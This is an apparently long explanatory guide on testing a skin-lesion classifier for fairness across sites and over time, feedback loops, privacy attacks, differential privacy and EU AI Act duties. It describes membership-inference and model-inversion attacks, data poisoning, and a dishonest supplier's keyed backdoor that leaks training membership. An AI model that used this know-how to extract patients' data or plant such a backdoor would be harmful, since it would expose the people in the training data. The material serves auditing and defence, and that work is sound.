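- **Groups may differ in how often each answer is right.** Suppose adversarial training costs 15 points of accuracy on malignant lesions and one point on benign ones. A group in which 10% of lesions are malignant then loses 2.4 points overall, and a group with 2% loses 1.3. The difference is small in overall accuracy, but the first group has five times as many additional missed cancers per 1,000 lesions.
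- **One group's cases may be harder.** If malignant lesions vary more in appearance on darker skin, or the training data contain few of them, the boundary could move against these patients as it moved against the hard class above. This is plausible, but the results for cats and ships do not establish it.

If the supplier retrains the lesion classifier to resist attacks, B should therefore ask for new results broken down by skin tone and true diagnosis together, from a test large enough to support that breakdown. If 10% of patients have darker skin and 10% of lesions in each group are malignant, only 100 of 10,000 photographs show a malignant lesion on darker skin. If the classifier went from finding 90% of these to finding 80%, the margin of error on that 10-point drop would be 9.8 points, so the test would only just detect that the classifier was missing twice as many of these cancers.

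## Checking that fairness lasts after deployment

Even if a supplier tests the lesion classifier on each group and closes the gaps it finds, the classifier may still work much worse for one group at the next hospital. Hospital B can check for this by testing a robustness claim whose target is a fairness measure instead of accuracy. The modifier is anything that may change after the test, such as the hospital, the year or the software.

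Suppose a later version of the classifier finds these shares of melanomas, a dangerous type of skin cancer:

| Melanomas | Found at A | Found at B | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| In lighter skin (90% of melanomas) | 88% | 87% | 1 point |
| In darker skin (10% of melanomas) | 86% | 74% | 12 points |
| All | 87.8% | 85.7% | 2.1 points |

The classifier passes with a tolerance of three points on the overall rate, but the gap between the groups grows from 2 points to 13. Of every 100 melanomas in darker skin, it misses 14 at A and 26 at B.

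Let G be the share found in lighter skin minus the share found in darker skin. Then

G_B − G_A = (drop for darker skin) − (drop for lighter skin) = 12 − 1 = 11.

A new site changes the gap only if it affects one group more than the other. A fairness claim can require |G_B| − |G_A| ≤ τ, with absolute values so that a gap in either direction counts. Like any robustness claim, it also needs fixed limits, here a maximum gap and a minimum level for each group.

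### What happens at new sites

The jump in the example is realistic. For *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions, using 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other cases from the same clinics, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

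A model's fairness where it was developed can be a misleading guide to its fairness elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For each model, they measured the gap between patient groups in how often it missed illness. Models that performed well overall in Boston also tended to do so elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable, and in five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

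Yang and colleagues also split the change in the gap by group, as in the formula above. One model, trained on X-rays from California, wrongly declared ill patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. A developer who knows this can look for what changed in the images of women.

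The same problem occurs outside medicine. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, used US census surveys to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained models in one state and tested them in the other 49. Accuracy could rise or fall in the new state, and so could the racial gap in positive predictions. Adjusting a model to give racial groups equal rates of positive predictions in the state where it was trained did not guarantee equal rates in the others.

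### Why a correction can backfire

Developers often correct a gap by giving each group its own cut-off. Suppose that at A, melanomas in lighter skin receive an average score of 0.70 and those in darker skin 0.60, and that each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. With a single cut-off of 0.50, the system would find 91% of the melanomas in lighter skin and 75% of those in darker skin. The supplier lowers the cut-off for darker skin to 0.40, so the system finds 91% of the melanomas in that group too.

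Now suppose B's camera exposes darker skin better, so that melanomas in both groups average 0.70. The original classifier would have had no gap at B, but with the corrected cut-offs it finds 98% of melanomas in darker skin and 91% in lighter skin, and it probably raises more false alarms for patients with darker skin. If B's camera were worse for darker skin than A's, the correction would be too small.

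In data from a Boston hospital, Schrouff and colleagues found that a fairness correction narrowed the gap between age groups in some intensive-care units but widened it in others. Their model predicted which patients would stay more than three days. They trained it on 80% of 17,641 patients from general units, then tested it on another 10% of them and on 10,442 patients from the hospital's two heart units. An adjustment meant to equalise error rates between age groups cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, but the gap rose to 11.4 points in the heart units. Before the adjustment, the model had performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively well for them in the heart units, so helping this group may have increased an advantage it already had there.

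It can therefore be better to fit the correction where the system will be used. When Ding and colleagues adjusted their income models separately in each state, the nationwide gap between White and Black people was 0.6 points, compared with 17.7 without adjustment. Accuracy was also one point higher than with a single nationwide adjustment. But this requires enough local data for every group, which B may not have.

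Another option is to choose a model that relies less on group membership. Yang and colleagues froze each model's internal features and tested how well a simple second model could predict a patient's age, sex or race from them. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and characteristic, the models whose features carried the least of this information had smaller fairness gaps, on average, than those chosen for the smallest gap on the original data. This method does not suit every disease. For example, sex affects the risk of breast cancer, so a model that ignored it would lose useful information.

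### What must stay the same

A fairness guarantee survives a move if the change leaves alone everything that the fairness measure depends on. Different measures depend on different things:

| Fairness measure | What must stay the same within each group | A change that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal positive rates | How often each kind of input occurs | Melanoma becomes more common in one group |
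| Equal error rates | What the inputs look like for each true diagnosis | A new camera blurs darker skin more |
| Equal precision or equal accuracy | Both the inputs and their link to the diagnoses | Either of the above |

If only the shares of the groups change, all these measures keep their values, although overall accuracy may fall. If melanoma becomes more common in one group but looks the same as before, equal error rates survive. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this and show why equal positive rates usually do not survive. If π is the share of a group's lesions that are malignant, the share the classifier flags is

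π × (share of malignant lesions found) + (1 − π) × (share of benign lesions wrongly flagged).

This share changes with π whenever the classifier is better than guessing, so equal positive rates stay equal only if the changes in the groups happen to cancel out. In a simulation, the gap in positive rates grew from almost zero to more than 20 percentage points as the groups' disease rates changed, while the gap in error rates stayed at about three points.

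Asiaee and Aryan also propose a way to restore equal positive rates by estimating the new disease rates from unlabelled data and then resetting each group's cut-off. In one test, this reduced the gap in positive rates from 10.6 points to 2 but increased the gap in error rates from about 3 points to 15, which would be a bad trade-off for a cancer test.

These results help B interpret its own gap. A change in how common melanoma is cannot explain why the classifier detects 74% of melanomas in darker skin instead of 86%. Unless the gap is due to chance, the melanomas must look different in the images, perhaps because of the camera or because patients come in at an earlier stage.

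An assumption can be partly tested. Schrouff and colleagues weighted their US and Colombian cases so that age and sex matched, then compared how common each condition was. They then weighted the cases again to match the conditions too, and compared the images. Age, conditions and images all differed between the two countries, so none of the guarantees applied. With few cases, such a test can easily miss a difference, so finding none does not show that the assumption holds.

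### Language models and changes in wording

A new instruction or a longer prompt can change a language model's fairness results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide which job applicants to interview. The applications were identical except for details that signalled race or gender. In a simple test, instructions not to discriminate almost eliminated differences between groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

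Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the problem. With one model, changing the race or gender signal reversed the decision on 63 CVs, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer should therefore test such a system by comparing its decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in those signals.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. Using artificial examples, they found the direction in which a model's internal values differed between groups, then moved every value along it to the midpoint. The differences stayed below 2.5 points in all their tests, including ones with real CVs. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Like the X-ray results, this suggests that fairness may transfer better when a model has less information about group membership. The models date from 2025 or earlier,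 so the figures may not apply to current ones.

The wording of a question can also affect how biased a model's answers are. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight small language models on questions about stereotypes, some worded positively and some negatively. On one benchmark, bias was on average twice as large with negative wording. One model's bias score for disability was 28 with negative wording and −13 with positive wording, where zero means no bias. The average is only about 7, which makes the model look much fairer than it is with either wording. Existing debiasing prompts often lowered average bias without removing the difference between wordings. A method that made the model consider the opposite wording before revising its answer reduced that difference by 92%, but needed four calls to the model per question.

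Some apparent unfairness may come from a model's general sensitivity to small changes in its input. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models for ranking job applicants could react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes in race or gender. Testers should therefore include some unrelated changes for comparison. Software settings may also affect fairness. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) measures the bias of two language models under 24 settings for generating text, which an operator can change without retraining the model.

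### Changes over time and after updates

A system can also become less fair over time while it is used in the same place. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes differently for different groups over time. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Ding and colleagues trained income models on nationwide data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in positive rates between groups hardly changed. However, nationwide figures could hide changes within states, and four years is a short time.

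In a longer study, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found more drift. Using records of 1.74 million operations on US veterans, they trained models on 2013 data to predict death, pneumonia and hospital readmission within 30 days, then tested them every quarter until 2023. The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, accuracy also fell more for Black patients than for White patients.

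Davis and colleagues also kept a second version of each model, which they updated whenever its predicted risks no longer matched outcomes in the whole population. Updating brought the gap between women and men in the readmission model almost back to its original size, but did not close the racial gap in the pneumonia model. In another case, the predicted risks of pneumonia had become less accurate for men, which narrowed the gap between men and women. Updating improved the predictions more for men than for women, so the gap widened again. The update was still an improvement, so B should look at each group's results as well as the gap.

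### How feedback loops work

Sometimes a system causes the shift itself. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe a feedback loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs influence the data it later receives. EU law has a specific duty on such loops for some systems that keep learning. For the lesion classifier, a loop could work like this:

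1. The classifier labels some melanomas benign.
2. Doctors take biopsies only of the lesions it flags. The missed melanomas go into the records as benign.
3. The supplier retrains the classifier on these records, so it learns that lesions like the missed ones are benign.
4. The new version flags fewer such lesions, so doctors examine even fewer of them, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose B sees 240 melanomas a year, 24 of them in darker skin. The classifier misses 26% of those 24, so about six go into the records with the wrong label. It misses 13% of the melanomas in lighter skin.

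A simple simulation with invented numbers shows how the gap in melanoma detection between lighter and darker skin can grow. In the simulation, each new version of the system misses every kind of melanoma the previous version missed. It also misses 2% of those previously found in lighter skin and 7% of those previously found in darker skin, where it has fewer confirmed examples to learn from.

| Version | Found in lighter skin | Found in darker skin | Gap | Gap in B's records |
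|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 74% | 13 points | 0 |
| After one retraining | 85% | 69% | 16 points | 0 |
| After two | 84% | 64% | 20 points | 0 |
| After three | 82% | 60% | 22 points | 0 |

The last column is zero because the records contain only the melanomas that the classifier found, so it appears to find 100% in both groups. In practice the loop would probably be weaker, since patients may return when a lesion grows, and a new version may recognise some melanomas despite the wrong labels. The medical studies above could not detect such a loop, because they tested models on existing records and the models had no influence on who was examined.

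To break the loop, B needs diagnoses that do not depend on the classifier. Random biopsies would provide them, but taking biopsies of 5% of the lesions that the classifier labelled benign would mean about 550 procedures a year to find about two missed melanomas. A more practical option would be for a dermatologist to examine a random sample of the patients with these lesions and for B to track later cancer diagnoses. The supplier should also keep a test set with biopsy results and never use it for training.

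### What to monitor, and how often

B should track the share of melanomas found and the share of false alarms in each group, and the gaps between groups. It will have to wait for diagnoses to calculate these, but it can check the share of lesions flagged in each group every week. Suppose 2% of lesions in darker skin are malignant, and the classifier finds 86% of these and wrongly flags 6.7% of the benign ones. It should then flag about 8.3% of all lesions in darker skin. If that figure rose to 12%, the formula above would imply that the share of malignant lesions had more than tripled. A new camera or a software fault would be a more likely explanation.

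However, the weekly check would not catch the failure in the opening example. If the classifier found 74% of melanomas in darker skin instead of 86%, the share of lesions flagged would fall by only 0.24 percentage points. With 100 lesions in darker skin a month, that is about one fewer flagged lesion every four months.

A quarterly check is a reasonable start for the measures that need diagnoses. Davis and colleagues checked quarterly, but did not test whether another interval would work better. B should also test after any new camera, software update or retraining.

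Small groups limit what any schedule of checks can achieve. Davis and colleagues had data on 1.74 million operations, but too few patients who were neither Black nor White to study them separately. In their first test, the share of deaths that the model flagged in advance was 8.6 points higher for women than for men, but the 95% interval ran from −22.5 to +21.5. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) likewise finds that fairness measures can vary greatly between samples, based on repeated draws of 1,000 cases from a credit dataset.

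B sees about two melanomas in darker skin a month, or six a quarter, so a single extra miss lowers the quarterly detection rate by 17 points. After a year, a measured rate of 74% would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the range would still include A's 86%. The margin would fall below the 12-point gap between the two rates only after about 52 melanomas, or 26 months. Ten similar hospitals with the same camera could reach that number in less than three months by pooling their results, subject to the rules on collecting data about ethnicity.

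If B cannot pool data, it has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to act. During those 26 months, the classifier would miss about six more melanomas in darker skin than at A's rate. B could instead have a dermatologist examine every patient with darker skin as soon as the measured rate falls below the agreed minimum, even if the drop might be due to chance. Some of these reviews would be unnecessary, but they would do far less harm than a missed melanoma.

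## Checking how robustness and privacy protection affect each other

If the supplier retrains the lesion classifier to resist altered photographs, the new version may make it easier for an attacker to find out whose photographs are in hospital A's training set. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the trained model, makes this harder and also gives some protection against bad training data. But it can lower accuracy, often most for small groups. Hospital B should therefore ask for new privacy, robustness and fairness tests whenever the supplier changes the training method.

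### A simple membership attack

A model usually does better on its training cases than on new ones. An attacker who has a patient's photograph and diagnosis can submit the photograph and guess "member" whenever the model gets the diagnosis right. This guess is correct for members that the model classifies correctly and for non-members that it gets wrong. If half the candidates are members, the attack's accuracy is

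½ · a_train + ½ · (1 − a_test) = ½ + ½ · (a_train − a_test),

where a_train and a_test are the model's accuracy on training and test photographs. If the lesion classifier is right on 99% of A's training photographs and 93% of its test photographs, the attack is correct 53% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss.

Now suppose that after adversarial training the classifier correctly classifies 90% of altered training photographs but only 60% of altered test photographs. An attacker who alters each photograph before submitting it will guess correctly 65% of the time.

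In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues measure such attacks by their advantage, which is twice the attack's accuracy, minus one. A coin toss therefore scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. They prove that the advantage of this simple attack equals the gap between training and test accuracy. The gaps here are 0.06 and 0.30.

The attack works better on groups for which the model performs badly on new cases, so these groups can have both less accurate results and less privacy. For example, if training accuracy is 99% for both skin-tone groups but test accuracy is 94% for patients with lighter skin and 84% for patients with darker skin, the attack is correct 52.5% of the time for the first group and 57.5% for the second.

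The assumption that half the candidates are members matters a lot. If only 1% of them were in the training set, a correct diagnosis on an altered photograph would raise the probability of membership from 1% to 1.5%. The attack is more worrying when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that someone was a patient at A.

A small gap does not prove that a model is safe. Yeom and colleagues designed a training procedure that secretly adds an extra input for each training record, computed with a key. The finished model works normally, but anyone with the key can compute a person's extra input and check how the model responds. This would require a dishonest supplier, but a model from an honest supplier can leak too. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) notes that models which generalise well may still reveal a small part of their training data. An attack that identified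 1% of people with certainty and guessed about everyone else would be only 50.5% accurate, so a test should also report how many people an attacker can identify with high confidence.

### Membership inference against robust models

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six ways of training robust models. Their attack classified an image as a member of the training set if the model's confidence in the right label was above a threshold, and they chose the threshold that worked best. Against robust models, the attack usually worked better when they altered each image first. The table compares their results with the simple formula. The accuracy figures are for unaltered images on models with ordinary training and altered images on models with adversarial training.

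| Images and training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images | Attack accuracy from the formula | Attack accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 100% | 95.0% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 96.1% | 46.6% | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| Yale Face, ordinary | 100% | 98.3% | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Yale Face, adversarial | 99.0% | 77.6% | 60.7% | 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 100% | 92.2% | 53.9% | 57.1% |
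| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 96.9% | 68.1% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

The measured attack is more accurate than the formula predicts because a model's confidence carries more information than whether its answer is right. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained model had a gap of 12.7 points, for which the formula gives 56%, but the confidence attack reached 74.9%. A supplier that reports only the gap in ordinary accuracy could therefore greatly understate the leak.

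Adversarial training increases the leak because it tries to keep the output constant around every training image, which gives each image more influence on the model. Song and colleagues tested this by removing ten training images at a time and retraining. The robust model's confidence on the missing images changed more than the ordinary model's. Stronger training also increased the leak, with attack accuracy rising from 66.5% to 72.4% and then 75.7% as they raised the largest allowed change from 2 to 4 and then 8 brightness levels.

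The leak differed between classes. The strongest attack on the robust CIFAR-10 model was 90.6% accurate for cats and 68.9% accurate for cars. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, adversarial training also protected cats less than any other class, so the same images can be poorly protected against both adversarial manipulation and privacy attacks.

Robust training did not always increase the leak. Three methods that provide mathematical guarantees left Fashion-MNIST models no more exposed than ordinary ones, with attack accuracy of at most 52.7%. These models reached only 75% to 90% accuracy even on their training images, so they had memorised little. When Song and colleagues used one of the methods on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which the model could fit well, attack accuracy rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%. On Yale Face, another of the methods made the attacker's advantage 4.5 times as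 large as it was against the ordinary model.

One countermeasure is to make the reported confidences less extreme without changing the labels. This weakens confidence attacks, but an attacker can still use the label alone, which by the formula would give 74.7% on the robust CIFAR-10 model. It is better to reduce the gap itself. Song and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's internal scores for altered and unaltered images similar:

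| Images | Accuracy on altered test images | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 77.6% → 88.5% | 96.7% → 94.8% | 68.8% → 63.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 68.1% → 78.7% | 90.9% → 87.0% | 64.5% → 51.5% |

Robustness on new images and privacy improved together, though ordinary accuracy fell somewhat. This is good evidence that robustness and privacy don't inevitably conflict, although the Yale Face model still leaked more information than a model with ordinary training. Song and colleagues leave open whether future methods can remove the conflict altogether.

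### Rebuilding faces from a model

In membership inference, the attacker already has the record, whereas in a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to recreate what the training data looked like. The attacked model is usually a face recogniser, in which each class is a person. The attacker starts with an artificial face and adjusts it until the model identifies it as the chosen person. A separate classifier then tests whether the result resembles that person.

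*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) found that three defences against this attack made models easier to fool with adversarial examples. Each percentage-point drop in reconstruction was accompanied by a drop of 0.31 to 5.4 points in accuracy under attack, depending on how much the attacker could change the input. The paper's explanation is that a model can recognise someone by visible features, such as the shape of the face, or by faint patterns that people cannot see. These patterns reveal little about the face, but are easy for an attacker to disturb.

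To test this, the researchers reversed adversarial training so that a model would rely on the faint patterns. The share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. Because they changed the features deliberately, this is stronger evidence than the correlation among existing defences.

They also trained a model on shuffled names, so that it could only memorise which face went with which name. The reconstructions failed, but the model correctly named 99.6% of its training images and only 0.1% of test images. By the simple formula, an attacker who knew the shuffled names could therefore infer membership with 99.8% accuracy. A model can resist reconstruction almost completely and still be vulnerable to membership inference.

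Stronger attacks suggest that the link between robustness and reconstruction holds for more defences than it first seemed to. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested the link on 13 kinds of model. With the standard attack, a formula fitted to the original defences explained only 32% of the variation in leakage, compared with 95% before. They then changed the attack's objective and made its steps ten times larger, which raised reconstruction success against one defence, NegLS, from 10.5% to 69.2%. With these stronger attacks, and a more robust classifier to evaluate the reconstructions, the formula explained 74% of the variation.

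The choice of judge had a large effect. For one adversarially trained model, the standard judge recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces and the robust judge recognised 90.1% of the same images. Neither figure is clearly correct, so a test report should give both. The stronger attacks are still convincing evidence that earlier tests overstated privacy, because a defence that only stops a badly tuned attack does not protect anyone.

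These results concern face recognisers and attackers with full access to the model. The lesion classifier's classes are "malignant" and "benign", so the same attack would probably produce a typical-looking lesion, not a particular patient's. Membership inference is the more pressing concern for A's patients.

### Keeping spare models

A supplier can also gain robustness by keeping several equally accurate models and switching when someone finds a way to fool the current one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, studied this with collections of small decision trees. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, switching gave better accuracy under attack when the trees in the collection were more varied. But an attacker who could see all the trees could reconstruct the training data more accurately from a more varied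 collection, because each tree revealed something different about the data.

The supplier can reduce this risk by keeping the spare models secret until it needs them, but can't remove it entirely, because an attacker can save each version's answers. Differential privacy quantifies the cumulative privacy loss. Ten models trained on the same records, each with ε = 0.1, can together reveal as much as one model with ε = 1.

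### How private training limits the effect of bad records

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one person's record. If they differ in k records, we can get from one to the other by changing one record at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so k steps multiply it by at most

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε).

Suppose someone slips mislabelled photographs into A's training data so that the classifier will call a certain melanoma benign. Without the bad records, training would produce a model with this fault 1% of the time. The table shows the highest possible probability with them:

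| Bad records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.7% | No useful limit |
| 50 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

Private training therefore protects against a few bad records if ε is small. It offers no guarantee against a large-scale attack on the data. It also offers none against someone who alters a photograph after training, because the inequality compares models trained on different data, not one trained model's responses to two versions of a photograph.

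### Applying the same mathematics to pixels

A method called PixelDP covers altered inputs by treating an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, describe how it works:

1. Add random noise inside the network, for example after its first layer. The larger the change the model has to withstand, the stronger the noise.
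2. Run the same image many times with fresh noise, and average the score for each label.
3. Guarantee the top label if its average score is far enough ahead of the next one.

In the simplest case, a permitted change to the image can divide the top label's average score by at most e^ε and multiply any other by at most e^ε. The top label therefore stays ahead if its score s₁ is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's score s₂. With the extra term δ for rare failures, the condition becomes

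s₁ > e^(2ε) · s₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

The experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. If the lesion classifier gave average scores of 0.90 for "malignant" and 0.10 for "benign", the right-hand side would be 0.92, so there would be no guarantee. Scores of 0.91 and 0.09 would be enough, because the right-hand side would fall to 0.85.

On ImageNet, noise designed for changes of L2 size 0.1 reduced ordinary accuracy from 77.5% to 68.3%, but kept accuracy above 60% under an attack of size 0.5, compared with 11% for the unprotected model. Noise designed for changes of size 1.0 reduced ordinary accuracy to 37.7%. Guaranteeing a prediction typically took about 300 runs and 42 times as long as a single run. PixelDP has to allow for sampling error in these runs, as does randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed a year later.

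PixelDP does not protect the training data, as *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) also points out. Song and colleagues found that PixelDP made membership inference more accurate. A supplier could truthfully advertise a classifier as "using differential privacy" when the guarantee covers only pixels, so B should ask what counts as a record.

### From robust statistics to private ones

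Statisticians have long called an estimate "robust" if a few bad records cannot distort it much. Dwork and Lei observed in 2009 that robust estimates are a good starting point for private ones, as Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) recall in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*.

The median shows why. Suppose A measured 101 lesions, with diameters of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 11.0 millimetres. The mean and median are both 6.0. If someone mistypes the smallest value as 1,000, the mean rises to 15.9 but the median only to 6.1.

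A can publish a private median as follows:

1. List the possible answers in advance, here every tenth of a millimetre from 1.0 to 11.0.
2. For each answer t, count the smallest number of records, s(t), that someone would have to change to make t the median. For 6.0 this is zero, and for 6.5 it is five.
3. Choose an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · s(t)/2).

Changing one person's record changes each count by at most one. The weights and their total then each change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires. With ε = 1, the published figure is within half a millimetre of the true median about 94% of the time. The method works well because the median is robust. Moving it far from 6.0 requires changing many records, so answers far from 6.0 have very small weights.

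Hopkins and colleagues prove a general version for harder problems, such as estimating the averages and spread of many measurements at once. For d measurements per patient and an error of α, the number of patients needed grows roughly as

d²/α² + d²/(αε),

leaving out logarithms and a term for δ. The second part is the price of privacy. It is α/ε times the first, so with α = 0.05 and ε = 1 it is only about 5% as large, if we ignore constants.

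The conversion also works in the other direction. Hopkins and colleagues cite a result by Georgiev and Hopkins that private methods are robust if they succeed with very high probability. This follows from the limit for k records. In the example, the published median is more than a millimetre off about 0.5% of the time. If someone changes three records, this failure rate can rise to at most 0.5% × e³, or about 10%. For six records, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so there is no guarantee. With a smaller initial failure rate, the guarantee would cover more changed records. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) belongs to the same line of research.

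This equivalence has limits. Hopkins and colleagues describe problems in which the best robust method does not lead to the best private one. Their results also concern changes to the data used for an estimate, whereas adversarial training deals with changes to a finished model's inputs. The results therefore do not contradict the finding that adversarially trained models leak more.

### Why small groups can lose more accuracy

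The limit e^(kε) restricts how much good records can help as well as how much bad ones can harm. Suppose A's training set contains ten photographs of a rare melanoma on darker skin. Without them, the trained model would recognise this melanoma 5% of the time. With ε = 0.1, adding them can raise this to at most 14%.

The usual private training method can also make it harder for a model to learn from small groups. At each step, it caps how much any one case can change the model, adds up the changes and then adds noise. Suppose a step uses 900 photographs of lighter skin and 100 of darker skin, the cap is 1, and the noise has a typical size of 20. The noise is then about 2% of the largest possible contribution from the lighter-skin photographs, but 20% of that from the darker-skin ones. The cap can also limit how much the model learns from cases it gets badly wrong, which are often from small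 groups.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that this happens in practice. Private training reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups and widened existing gaps. In one test, a private gender classifier did much worse on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones.

Pre-training can reduce the problem. The developer trains a model on public images first and uses the private records only to adapt it, so the model has less to learn through the noise. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) reported accuracy close to that of non-private models. Their private medical classifiers had no larger gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones. This is encouraging for the lesion classifier, but if the public images include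 few lesions on darker skin, the model still has to learn about them from A's records. The privacy guarantee also does not cover people in the public images.

Another approach is to train models with different values of ε and different limits on group gaps, then let the people responsible compare them and choose one. *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) does this and reports smaller gaps than with automated methods. This could help A and B agree on a model, but every model trained on the same records adds to the total privacy loss, so the ε of the chosen model may understate the privacy loss from training all of them.

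### Does private training make models easier to fool?

Researchers disagree about how differential privacy affects robustness. Hsu and colleagues cite studies by Tursynbek and others (2020) and Boenisch and others (2021) in which it reduced robustness to altered inputs. Torp and colleagues discuss work by Zhang and Bu (2023) in which private models could also be robust. Both can be true, because the definition of differential privacy does not limit how sharply a model's output changes with its input. The result depends on the data, the amount of noise, the cap on each training example's influence, and any pre-training.

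The choice of attack can also change the result, as it did for model inversion. B should therefore treat a claim in either direction as a prediction about the lesion classifier, and ask the supplier to test that prediction with an attack adapted to the private version.

### How defences interact more generally

*SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how a defence against one risk can increase or reduce others, and proposes that overfitting and memorisation explain many of these effects. This explanation fits the membership results well, since robust models leaked most when they fitted altered training images much better than altered test images. But the model that memorised shuffled names resisted reconstruction, so the explanation fits those results less well.

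Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, list conflicts that other researchers have found. Defences against manipulation can make membership inference and data reconstruction easier, and can help an attacker estimate facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share of women. Fairness methods can make membership inference easier and weaken security. When Bosri and colleagues asked 777 people in the United States which risks they would accept, the answers depended heavily on the setting, such as hiring or prison sentencing.

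How fairness methods affect privacy matters to B because the supplier may use one to close the skin-tone gap. After Sagawa and colleagues trained their bird classifier for the worst-off group, its accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points higher on training data than on test data. By the simple formula, a membership attack would be correct 57.7% of the time for that group, compared with 50.5% for the largest group.

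### What to ask the supplier for

B cannot run a membership test itself, because it has no right to see A's training photographs. Hospital A, the supplier or an independent tester has to run it, subject to the legal rules on using those records. The tester should attack the version that B will use, with both original and altered photographs, and report results for each skin-tone group.

With 1,000 training photographs and 1,000 others, the margin of error on the attack's accuracy is about 2.2 points, which is small enough to distinguish 53% from the 50% expected by guessing. With 100 of each from patients with darker skin, the margin is 6.9 points, so the test could only just detect an accuracy of 57.5%. The tester should therefore include extra photographs from small groups, as in the robustness tests.

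If the supplier claims differential privacy, B also needs to know ε, δ, whether the guarantee covers a person or a single photograph, and how many models the supplier trained on the same records. A large ε means that the guarantee is weak, not that the model leaks. A successful membership attack does show a leak. If the attack fails, the model may still leak, because the tester may have used a poor attack.

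## Meeting EU rules on robustness and personal data

Many of the tests described so far correspond to legal duties in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems, and the GDPR governs the personal data that suppliers and hospitals use to build and test them. The AI Act places most of its duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and assisting robotic surgery as examples.

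The skin-lesion classifier would normally be high-risk too, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. Its supplier, which the Act calls the provider, has to make sure it meets the requirements. Hospital B is a deployer and mainly has to follow the system's instructions for use.

### The five paragraphs of Article 15

The Act's robustness rules are in Article 15. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* contains no numbers and leaves most of the important terms open:

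| Paragraph | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle | What is appropriate, and what is consistent |
| 2 | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement | Which ones, and by when |
| 3 | The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the supplier measured it | Which measure to use |
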